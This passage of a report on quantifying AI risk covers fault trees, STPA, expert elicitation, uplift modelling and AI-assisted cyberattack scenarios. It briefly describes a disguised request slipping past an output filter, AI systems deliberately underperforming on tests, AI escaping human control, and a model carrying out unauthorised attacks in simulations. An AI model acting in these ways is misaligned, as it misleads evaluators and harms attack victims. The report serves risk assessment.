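If the three steps in a causal chain have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the probability of the whole chain is 0.072. Making the first step certain raises this to 0.08, and making the last step certain raises it to 0.09, but making the middle step certain raises it to 0.72. An AI system could therefore increase the risk far more by helping with the middle step than by helping with either of the others, so evaluators should test AI systems on the bottleneck first.

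In a plain chain, halving the probability of any step halves the total probability, so defenders should choose the step whose probability is easiest to reduce, whether or not it is the bottleneck. In the hospital tree, making either A or B certain raises the risk to 0.30, and making C certain raises it to 0.28. No event is a clear bottleneck, but the best safeguard still depends on how far the hospital can reduce the probability of each one.

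NASA distinguishes between how much the risk would fall if an event became impossible and how much it would rise if the event became certain. Its handbook also reports that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a fault tree contribute significantly to the risk. If that holds for AI, analysts can estimate most steps roughly and spend their time on the few that matter most. But the figure comes from engineered systems with known parts, so it is only weak evidence about AI.

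Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that instead counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. Murray and colleagues prefer to use probability because it applies to more kinds of risk and does not require them to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit. But measuring resources can identify bottlenecks that are easy to miss when looking only at probability. A step that almost always succeeds may still take a team three months. If AI cuts that to three days, the chance of success barely changes, but the team can attack far more often, which raises the first term of the risk equation.

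### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A system can cause harm without any part of it breaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses this by treating safety as a control problem. The analyst diagrams who or what gives commands, what they control and what information comes back, then looks for unsafe control actions: a command that is unsafe to give, a necessary command that is missing, or a command that comes too early, comes too late or lasts for the wrong length of time. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Nancy Leveson proposed the underlying accident model in the early 2000s and later developed the method with a colleague, Thomas.

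Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a language model. In their example, an automated filter checks the model's answers, and a team of people can override it. A user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, the filter approves the answer, and the human override comes too late. The harm results from the delay and from information the filter lacked, even if both the filter and the override worked as designed.

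STPA suits loss of control, where the central question is whether people get accurate information in time to act on it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published argument for controlling an AI system and found causes of failure that less structured methods may miss.

The method could also help with authoritarian control. An analyst could draw the legislature, the courts and the military command as controllers of the security forces, then ask what happens if automated forces obey an order from one controller without the others knowing. But the method requires people to agree on what counts as a loss. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but *From Silos to Systems* emphasises that harms from AI are often contested. For example, a government may think its surveillance system is working well when its opponents consider it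 most dangerous.

STPA gives analysts a list of unsafe actions and their possible causes, but no probabilities. To estimate those, they have to build the list into a tree or network.

### Unknown failures, adaptive opponents and feedback

Trees contain only the failures that someone thought of, and NASA stresses that a fault tree also leaves out any fault that the analyst did not judge realistic. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by searching through a system's aspects before they draw any pathways. Another response is to add a branch for all unnamed causes. If the hospital tree included a 5% chance of some other kind of break-in, the risk would rise from 0.084 to about 0.095. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the value of such a term but set it to zero for simplicity. Any figure for this term is a guess, and zero is the lowest possible.

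An opponent can also change the tree by adapting. The estimate that removing the software flaw would cut the hospital's risk to 0.03 assumed that attackers who relied on the flaw would give up. If some of them switch to stealing passwords and A rises from 0.1 to 0.14, removing the flaw is no better than halving C. If A rises to 0.28, removing it doesn't reduce the risk at all. Touzet and colleagues note that someone whose first 100 phishing attempts fail will design the next one differently, so treating attempts as independent, with the same odds each time, underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

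Jackson and colleagues list several ways to represent this behaviour. Analysts can give each event a separate node for each period, specify how defenders respond to an attack, or simulate many attackers and defenders who react to one another (agent-based modelling). All of these require more numbers that nobody has measured. The alternative is to keep the diagram simple and redraw it often, although the specialists at their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

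Feedback loops cause the most trouble for persuasion and authoritarian control. A government that watches its critics may face less protest, which lets it extend its surveillance further. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. An analyst can instead draw the network once for each year, with arrows from one year's surveillance to the next year's protest, but five factors over ten years then need 50 nodes. NASA's handbook includes dynamic fault trees, which account for the order of failures and can be converted into Markov models, which describe how a system moves between states. Murray and colleagues caution that Markov models need many states and figures that people rarely observe. For a lasting authoritarian regime, drawing the loop without numbers seems better than leaving it out, because the loop may be why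 the regime lasts.

There was no agreement on which diagram suits which AI risk, so the workshop's participants increasingly favoured using several models with different structures. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and that ranking is often what a decision-maker needs to know. The shared result is weaker evidence if the same people drew both diagrams from the same list of failures.

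## Putting numbers on the chain

A diagram shows which steps lead to a harm, but not how often anyone completes them. An engineer can count how many times a pump has failed. Analysts have few records of AI helping a criminal through a company's defences, so they combine older statistics, test scores and expert opinion. Murray and colleagues set out a way to do this in December 2025, in six steps:

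1. Define the scenarios.
2. Break each one into the quantities of the risk equation.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each quantity when attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as test scores, from which to infer how AI changes those quantities.
5. Estimate the uplift for AI systems of different abilities.
6. Combine everything into an estimate of the yearly harm.

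The first two steps are choosing a scenario and drawing its chain. The researchers have applied the whole method to their nine cyberattack scenarios. The approach has a precedent in biology. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, considered a case in which AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the practical obstacles also gave worrying results. It estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

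### Estimating the baseline

Analysts first estimate the risk without AI because most records cover incidents that didn't involve it. Murray and colleagues take their figures from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and have an expert review each model. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they estimated a 50% chance that attackers manage to run their code on the victim's machines, with a range from 20% to 90%, but noted that the source material was weak.

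To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the justifications to match. They raised that 50% to 85%, for example, and lowered the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three changes and suggested about 60% in place of the 85%. But he had been told that some values might be false, and the changes were large. The experiment shows that a reviewer can catch a badly wrong number, but it provides little evidence about whether the other nine were right.

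### Choosing what to measure

Several kinds of evidence could serve as key risk indicators. In red-teaming, specialists try to make a system behave harmfully. Uplift studies compare people who do a task with AI and people who do it without. Murray and colleagues consider these two the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and their results apply only to one system, which is soon replaced by a newer one. There are still too few reports of incidents involving AI. The researchers therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks that are cheap to run on many systems.

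A benchmark's tasks should resemble the step in the attack, and other researchers should accept the benchmark as a fair measure. Even the best systems must still fail some of the tasks, because a test that every system passes can't be used to compare them. The researchers must also be able to rank the tasks by difficulty, since they will ask experts about the hardest task a system can solve.

The tests only loosely match real attacks. The method assigns one benchmark to each quantity, even when several abilities matter. Tests can also understate what a system can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. This error would lower the estimates in every scenario, so averaging over scenarios would not remove it. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an error would outweigh every other quantity if they included it in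 their models.

### Asking experts

Experts estimate how test scores relate to real attacks. They answer questions such as "If this is the hardest coding task an AI system can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to develop this type of malware?" "Can solve" means that the system succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them. Suppose the experts put an attack's chance of success at 0.045 with a system that can solve the third task, and at 0.06 with one that can solve the fourth. The analysts would estimate 0.0525 for a system halfway between the two.

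The researchers collect the answers using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a modified Delphi study. Each expert first studies the scenario alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The organisers then bring the group together to discuss the largest disagreements, and skilled forecasters question the experts' reasoning. Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The organisers combine these second estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

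For each quantity, an expert gives four answers:

- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- a best guess;
- how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

The first three answers form a three-point estimate. Someone asked only for a best guess can avoid thinking about how wrong it might be, so the protocol includes the extra questions to reduce overconfidence.

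One model may contain tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, and can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts and saved some effort by not asking them about steps that attackers already pass more than 85% of the time, where AI can add little.

The researchers also tried using a language model in place of experts. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, told it that it had been overconfident in the past, and averaged the results. Its estimates closely followed the trend of one of two human groups. But it gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how much attackers would benefit from systems that had mastered Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. When the researchers switched between two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, its estimates stayed within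 3.6 percentage points of each other, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that 50 criminal groups attack medium-sized manufacturers, and each makes four attempts a year. To succeed, a group has to enter the network (probability 0.3), take over an administrator's account (0.2) and lock the production systems before staff react (0.5). The chance of completing all three steps is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.03. Each successful attack costs $20 million, so the baseline is:

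50 × 4 × 0.03 × $20 million = $120 million a year

Then an AI system becomes available that writes convincing emails and finds badly protected accounts. Another 25 groups start attacking, and every group can now manage six attempts a year. The chance of entering the network rises to 0.42 and the chance of taking over an account rises to 0.25, while the last step stays at 0.5. The overall chance of success is now 0.0525, and the yearly damage is:

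75 × 6 × 0.0525 × $20 million = $472.5 million

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 0.03 | 0.0525 | 1.75 |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $20 million | 1 |
| Yearly damage | $120 million | $472.5 million | 3.94 |

The damage almost quadruples even though no single factor doubles. Most of the rise comes from the number of attempts, which rises to 2.25 times its original level (1.5 × 1.5). That alone would raise the damage to $270 million, while the better chance of success alone would raise it to $210 million. A developer who tested only whether the system makes an attack more likely to succeed would therefore miss the larger effect.

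Those two separate increases, $150 million and $90 million, add up to $240 million, but the uplift is $352.5 million. The other $112.5 million arises because the additional attempts also succeed more often. There is no single correct way to divide that amount between the two causes, so reporting the multipliers is clearer.

### From a point to a range

The $472.5 million figure was calculated as if every input were known. Suppose instead that an expert's best guess for the number of attempts is 6, and she is 85% confident that the true value lies between 4 and 10. The analyst now fits a distribution, which means choosing a curve that matches her estimates. A curve that starts at 3, peaks at 6 and ends at 15 fits well, because about 84% of the area under it lies between 4 and 10.

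Murray and colleagues use a curve of this kind, the PERT distribution, for quantities that have no natural upper limit. Its mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For the attempts, this gives (3 + 24 + 15) / 6, or 7. For probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the damage per attack is also uncertain, with a lowest value of $5 million, a most likely value of $20 million and a highest value of $80 million. To keep the arithmetic short, let each quantity take only its three values, with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. These weights give the same means as the curves. If the two quantities are independent, there are nine possible results, shown here in millions of dollars a year:

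| Attempts per group | $5 million per attack | $20 million per attack | $80 million per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 236 | 945 |
| 6 | 118 | 472.5 | 1,890 |
| 15 | 295 | 1,181 | 4,725 |

The most likely result is still $472.5 million, but the average is now $758 million because the high values lie further from the best guess than the low ones do. There is a 25% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion. An official who wanted to keep damage below that level might consider the risk acceptable based on the point estimate alone, but not after seeing the range.

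Monte Carlo simulation does the same calculation with the full curves. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, picking likelier values more often, and multiplies them. One draw might be 5.1 attempts and $34 million per attack, which gives $683 million a year. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the share of results above $1 billion is the estimated chance of exceeding that amount. The full curves would give the same average as the table but slightly different percentages.

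The ranges also show where more research would help. In the example, the highest value for damage is 16 times the lowest, compared with only five times for attempts. Better data on losses would therefore narrow the final estimate more than better data on attempts.

When several experts give estimates, Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each run from one expert, chosen at random. If one expert's answers imply about $200 million a year and another's imply about $2 billion, the results form two clusters. Averaging the two estimates first would give about $1.1 billion, which matches neither expert's view.

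The simulation can still understate the danger in two ways. First, it assumes that damage and the frequency of attempts are independent, but they will tend to be high together if profitable attacks attract more attempts. In the extreme case, where both are always low, medium or high at the same time, the average rises from $758 million to $1.1 billion, and the chance of the worst result rises from 1 in 36 to 1 in 6.

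The other is that the curves describe the experts' uncertainty about averages, not the variation from one attack or year to the next. Even if every input in the worked example were exactly right, most years would have between about 14 and 33 successful attacks, and a single attack might cost $3 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk when rare events cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling extreme cases separately. This is a serious limitation for work on catastrophes, which are extreme cases by definition.

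### The choice of baseline

Uplift depends on what the analyst compares the new system with. Suppose attackers in the worked example already use AI, which has raised the yearly damage to $400 million. The new system then adds $352.5 million compared with a world without AI, but $72.5 million compared with today's AI. If a rival already sells an equally capable system, a developer could argue that its own release adds nothing, although the attacks are the same whichever comparison is used.

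In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between static and moving baselines. A static baseline is fixed at one date, such as 2023, while a moving baseline includes whatever is available when the developer makes its decision. Developers call the additional risk above a moving baseline "marginal risk".

There is a good case for using a moving baseline to judge what a particular release would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models anyone can download, argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a static baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

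The drawback is what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable on its own, add up to a large one. Suppose developers release any system that adds less than 20% to the current damage. Starting from $120 million, eight releases that each add just under 20% would raise the damage to about $516 million without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit of $200 million would have stopped the third release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk grow exponentially, as it does in this example.

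*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Comparisons with rivals also create bad incentives. The same paper points out that if each company expects the others to be reckless, each has an excuse to be reckless too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI analysis of company policies, also questions the assumption that matching a rival's weaker safeguards leaves total risk unchanged. Accidents such as harmful medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so a second unsafe product can add to the harm. If one company lowers its safeguards, many others could also do so at once.

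Developers used different baselines in June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic first assessed a model, before safeguards, against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI could adjust its requirements after a rival's release only if it confirmed that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledged the change. Microsoft and Meta compared new models with what was already available, including other companies' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework later allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline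 they mean.

Developers could report both figures, since they come from the same model. The moving baseline shows what one release changes, and the static baseline shows how far the total has risen. The static figure will become harder to estimate as more attackers use AI, because new incident data will include AI-assisted attacks. Harms that only an AI system could cause, such as its escape from human control, have no ordinary baseline to estimate.

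### Order-of-magnitude bands

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because they doubt that anyone can give precise probabilities for events with little or no history. They suggest this formula for the likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given that it exists) × P(harm given misuse)

Suppose an assessor puts the first probability between 0.1 and 1, and each of the other two between 0.01 and 0.1. The product then lies between 0.00001 and 0.01, a range that spans a factor of 1,000, although each input spans only a factor of ten. Multiplying the midpoints of the three bands on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.0003, but this single figure looks more certain than the inputs were.

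Assessors can place scenarios in bands much faster than experts can complete a Delphi study, and can cover far more of them. Bands also avoid false precision when nobody knows whether a probability is 2% or 6%. But they can misrepresent the size of a change. In the worked example, the damage almost quadruples but stays in the $100 million to $1 billion band, while a rise from $95 million to $105 million would move a scenario up into that band.

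The formula also combines the number of attackers, their attempts and every step of the attack into two probabilities, so it cannot show where a safeguard would help. Once a capability is known to exist, the first term is 1 and the result depends only on those two probabilities. Bands therefore seem best for deciding which scenarios need a full model, and for harms where the experts' ranges would be at least as wide as the bands.

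### Objections to quantification

A figure such as $472.5 million can look more certain than the word "severe", even when both rest on the same guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that scores can hide uncertainty, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Murray and colleagues answer that they report ranges, and that vague words are worse because nobody can show them to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no change, the analysts have to look for their mistake. This reply is convincing for frequent harms such as ransomware, but for rare catastrophes it may take too long for events to contradict an estimate.

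The estimates rely on too few experts. Murray and colleagues used one reviewer for each baseline, nine people for the uplift estimates and one person to check the language model's values. Specialists in both AI and biology may be even scarcer. The researchers' answer is to use several experts and a structured protocol, which limits the influence of any one person's bias but cannot remove a bias the experts share.

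Analysts can't yet check most of these estimates against harm that AI has caused. An absence of attacks does set an upper limit on a risk, as Murray and colleagues note for biological weapons, but the limit can be loose. If a type of attack were equally likely every year, 30 years without one would rule out only probabilities above about 10% a year, at the 95% confidence level. Yearly probabilities of 1% and 0.01% would both be consistent with that record.

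The researchers propose publishing predictions before uplift studies and then comparing them with the results. They also suggest that security companies look for the effects the models predict, such as more ransomware attacks per group. But AI systems and attack rates are changing at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which system caused a change, or whether any did. Uplift studies avoid this problem by comparing people who have a given system with people who don't, but they test only some steps in the chain.

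**Asking for the final figure.** Analysts could skip the chain, describe the AI system to the experts and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts similarly asked about whole risks. Experts can then allow for effects that a fixed model leaves out, for example that profitable attacks might attract new criminals or that heavy losses might lead companies to improve their defences. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure of the model, which the organisers chose, and the model's output won't show this disagreement.

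The modellers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer, and that two experts who give different totals may have imagined different attacks. A total also doesn't show which step to defend. But Murray and colleagues concede that dividing a question too finely has a similar problem, because experts may picture different methods for each step, so their combined answers may not describe any possible attack.

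Settling this disagreement requires evidence about which kind of estimate is more accurate. Until then, analysts could ask the same experts for both a total and estimates for each step, taking the total first so that the chain does not influence it. If an expert's total is $2 billion but her answers for the individual steps multiply to $200 million, she can explain what the chain leaves out or revise one of her estimates.

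## AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the easiest of the four pathways to put numbers on, because criminals attack every day and AI systems can already do part of the work. The assumed chain has five links:

- actor: a person, a criminal group or a state decides to attack;
- access: the attacker gets into a first computer, for example through a flaw in its software or with a stolen password;
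- spread: the attacker reaches other machines, in one organisation or in many;
- effect: the attacker steals, locks or destroys data, or disrupts machinery that the computers control;
- damage: the victims lose money and services until they recover, and sometimes people are hurt.

The Frontier Model Forum advises AI companies to describe scenarios at about this level of detail and then look for the stages where AI would help an attacker most.

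### When the damage becomes catastrophic

Most attacks that complete this chain are costly but not catastrophic. Murray and colleagues estimate that a successful ransomware attack on a small business costs about $0.8 million, roughly four-fifths of it for recovery and the rest for the ransom. A single incident would have to include about 1,250 such attacks to reach California's $1 billion threshold, and 125,000 to reach the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey.

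An incident can get that large if the attack spreads to a huge number of victims before anyone stops it, or if it hits something that a huge number of people depend on. The power grid is the usual example of the second. In one of GovAI's *Threat Modeling* reports (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe finds that an attack on the US grid would have to cut off about 100 million people for about a week to be catastrophic. That is 700 million person-days without power, about 10,000 times the disruption from the worst grid cyberattack so far. Murray and colleagues model two grid attacks, and the larger cuts off only about a million customers.

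### Four kinds of uplift

AI can enable people who previously lacked the skill to carry out cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues consulted nine cybersecurity experts about ransomware, who disagreed over how many new attackers AI would add. Some argued that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware business is non-technical. For example, LockBit, which rents its ransomware to partners, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new attackers to reuse old ransomware code without joining a group, although victims may not believe threats from attackers they have never heard of.

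AI can also let each attacker make more attempts. The researchers roughly estimate that half of ransomware attacks fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days, for an average of 4.25 days. If AI halved that average, a group could attack about twice as often. Some experts doubted that groups would want to, since every attack risks attracting attention. The researchers count both extra attackers and extra attempts as "volume uplift".

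"Efficacy uplift", an increase in an attack's chance of success, is the easiest kind of uplift to connect with test scores. The size of the increase depends on the obstacle. An AI system that is good at exploiting software flaws might get attackers into a network almost every time, but it cannot delete an offline backup.

Finally, AI might put larger and better-defended victims within reach, which the researchers call "target uplift". They modelled the same attack on a small and a large target, and found no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware. For attacks on electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

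Target uplift matters most for catastrophes and is the hardest kind of uplift to model. If nobody currently attempts a certain attack, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by an uplift factor still gives zero. Analysts then have to choose an absolute number of future attackers without a past rate to start from, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI's nine models cover attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. The last column of the table gives the estimated change in yearly damage when attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025.

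| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Small and medium-sized firms | Redirecting invoice payments after a phishing email | Largest rise |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Clinics, law firms and other holders of sensitive data | Stealing data and demanding money | Rise |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rise |
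| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Overloading online services | Rise |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Smaller businesses | Ransomware | Rise |
| Criminal syndicate (OC3) | Large companies | Ransomware | Fall |
| State (OC4) | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Rise |
| State (OC4) | Electricity company serving several US states | Sabotage | Rise |
| Leading state (OC5) | Weapons and aerospace manufacturer | Espionage | Fall |

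The researchers built each chain from the 14 categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK. They approached 43 experts, nine of whom estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against smaller businesses. The estimates for the other eight scenarios come only from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model that stood in for experts.

The ransomware scenario starts from 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. They get into the network 60% of the time, run their code 50% of the time, gain administrator rights 70% of the time and reach the other machines they need 65% of the time. Five further steps each succeed 80% to 90% of the time. The chance of completing the attack is 6.4%, and the baseline damage is:

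10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Some of these inputs are educated guesses. The researchers made three rough estimates of the number of attempts. They got 150 based on how much work a ten-person group can do, 350 based on the number of known successes, and 400 based on how often a group would need to succeed to stay motivated. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. To check the model, they extended the scenario to all ransomware crews and got about $600 million in ransoms a year. This is at least plausible, since the analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024.

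The table below gives the language model's estimates for the same scenario with AI. Each cell shows the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Quantity | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
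| Yearly damage | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The most likely damage is nearly twice as high with the stronger AI as with the weaker one. Neither figure is comparable with the $102 million baseline, which was calculated by multiplying best guesses. The estimates with AI come from a simulation with a long tail of high values, so the most likely result is far below the average. The width of the ranges matters more than the central figures, because the high end for the October 2025 AI is about 200 times the low end.

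The human experts expected much larger increases in this scenario than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. If the language model's estimates are similarly low in the other eight risk models, those models understate the risk.

The two falls in damage are probably not evidence that AI protects large companies or arms manufacturers. The explanation the language model generated was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, which is that the language model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline. This can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the baseline for some quantity runs from 3 to 15 with a best guess of 6, its average is 7. If the language model keeps the 6 but gives a range from 4 to 8, the average drops to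 6. A drop of that size in all four factors of the risk equation would cut the damage almost in half.

No single factor drives the increases in the other seven scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as whether criminals lack skill or contacts.

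### GovAI's model of a computer worm

None of the nine scenarios includes an attack that spreads by itself across the world. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which Halstead and Righetti (2026) wrote for GovAI, analyses such attacks by worms that lock, wipe or corrupt data. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another, so the attacker does not have to break into each machine.

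The bottleneck, in their analysis, is writing what they call an "elite exploit", a piece of code that takes advantage of software flaws and has four properties:

- it works without the victim clicking or opening anything;
- it lets the attacker run code on the machine from a distance;
- it gives at least an administrator's control;
- it works on more than 10 million systems.

The best evidence that developing exploits is the hard part comes from the events of 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, plausibly the two most damaging cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Worst-case versions could plausibly have cost around $100 billion, but WannaCry contained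 an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine.

To estimate what AI would add, Halstead and Righetti defined a level of uplift at which 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time with access to leading AI systems, could develop an elite exploit in three months. They assumed by default that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. Their survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, and between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters answered each wave.

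The study estimated the risk both from its components and as a whole, which makes it a small test of the disagreement about whether to ask experts for a final figure. Multiplying attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

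The two methods therefore agree on the order of magnitude, although they measure slightly different things and the respondents had read an earlier version of the report. This agreement supports the arithmetic more than the assumptions the methods share.

The baseline deserves more scrutiny than the uplift. If damage rises no more than fivefold and reaches at least $10 billion a year, the respondents must have assumed at least $2 billion a year without better AI. Damage from WannaCry and NotPetya together averaged about $0.4 billion a year from 1998 to 2023. The higher figure is defensible if it allows for worms much worse than any so far, since a 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack would by itself add $2 billion to expected annual damage. Most of the expected damage would then come from an attack larger than any that has happened.

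The survey also predates the largest recent advance. At the time of the survey, leading AI systems were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits, which changed in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti do not think AI had met their standard when they wrote, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. However, they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable system of the same ability would meet it. The median expert had predicted this level of uplift for 2031 and the median forecaster for 2029, and both dates now look late.

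### Measuring what each step costs

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez and colleagues, examines how much time, effort and knowledge AI would save an attacker. The researchers collect typical attack chains and look for the stages that require the most of these resources or are hardest to carry out at scale. They ask experts to estimate the relative resources each stage required in historical attacks. They then consider whether the abilities AI systems show in tests could automate or simplify the most demanding stages.

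In a hypothetical 100-day attack, a team spends 60 days writing an exploit, 10 choosing a victim and 30 on everything else. An AI system that makes choosing a victim ten times faster saves 9 days, so the team can make about 10% more attacks in the same time. A system that makes writing the exploit ten times faster saves 54 days, so the team can make more than twice as many. A tester who only counted the stages each system speeds up would rate the two systems as equal.

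Cost estimates are useful for planning defence, because defenders can do most to disrupt attackers at the stages that are expensive for them. They are less useful for assessing catastrophic risk, because the method does not estimate yearly damage, and the cost of a historical attack is not enough to estimate how many people would attempt it at a tenth of the price. Halstead and Righetti's model starts with a similar bottleneck and adds attackers' willingness to attack and the resulting damage, which account for most of the uncertainty.

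### What AI systems can do now

The clearest public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Tests on these ranges are closer to real attacks than separate puzzles are, because the AI has to complete many steps in sequence.

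Progress during 2026 was fast. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and that no system had yet completed Cooling Tower. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

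Ten attempts are too few to compare systems precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. A small improvement in reliability at each step also greatly increases the chance of finishing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require 96.3% reliability at each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because every system had failed it before.

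AISI measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Systems that anyone can download pose a separate risk because their safeguards are easier to remove. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading systems in AISI's tests. AISI has since found smaller gaps, but it cautions that these do not predict whether downloadable systems will match the recent jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

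OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Halstead and Righetti note that OpenAI's framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. The level describes what the model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it without restrictions. AISI reported the same month that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which is a problem of control more than of misuse.

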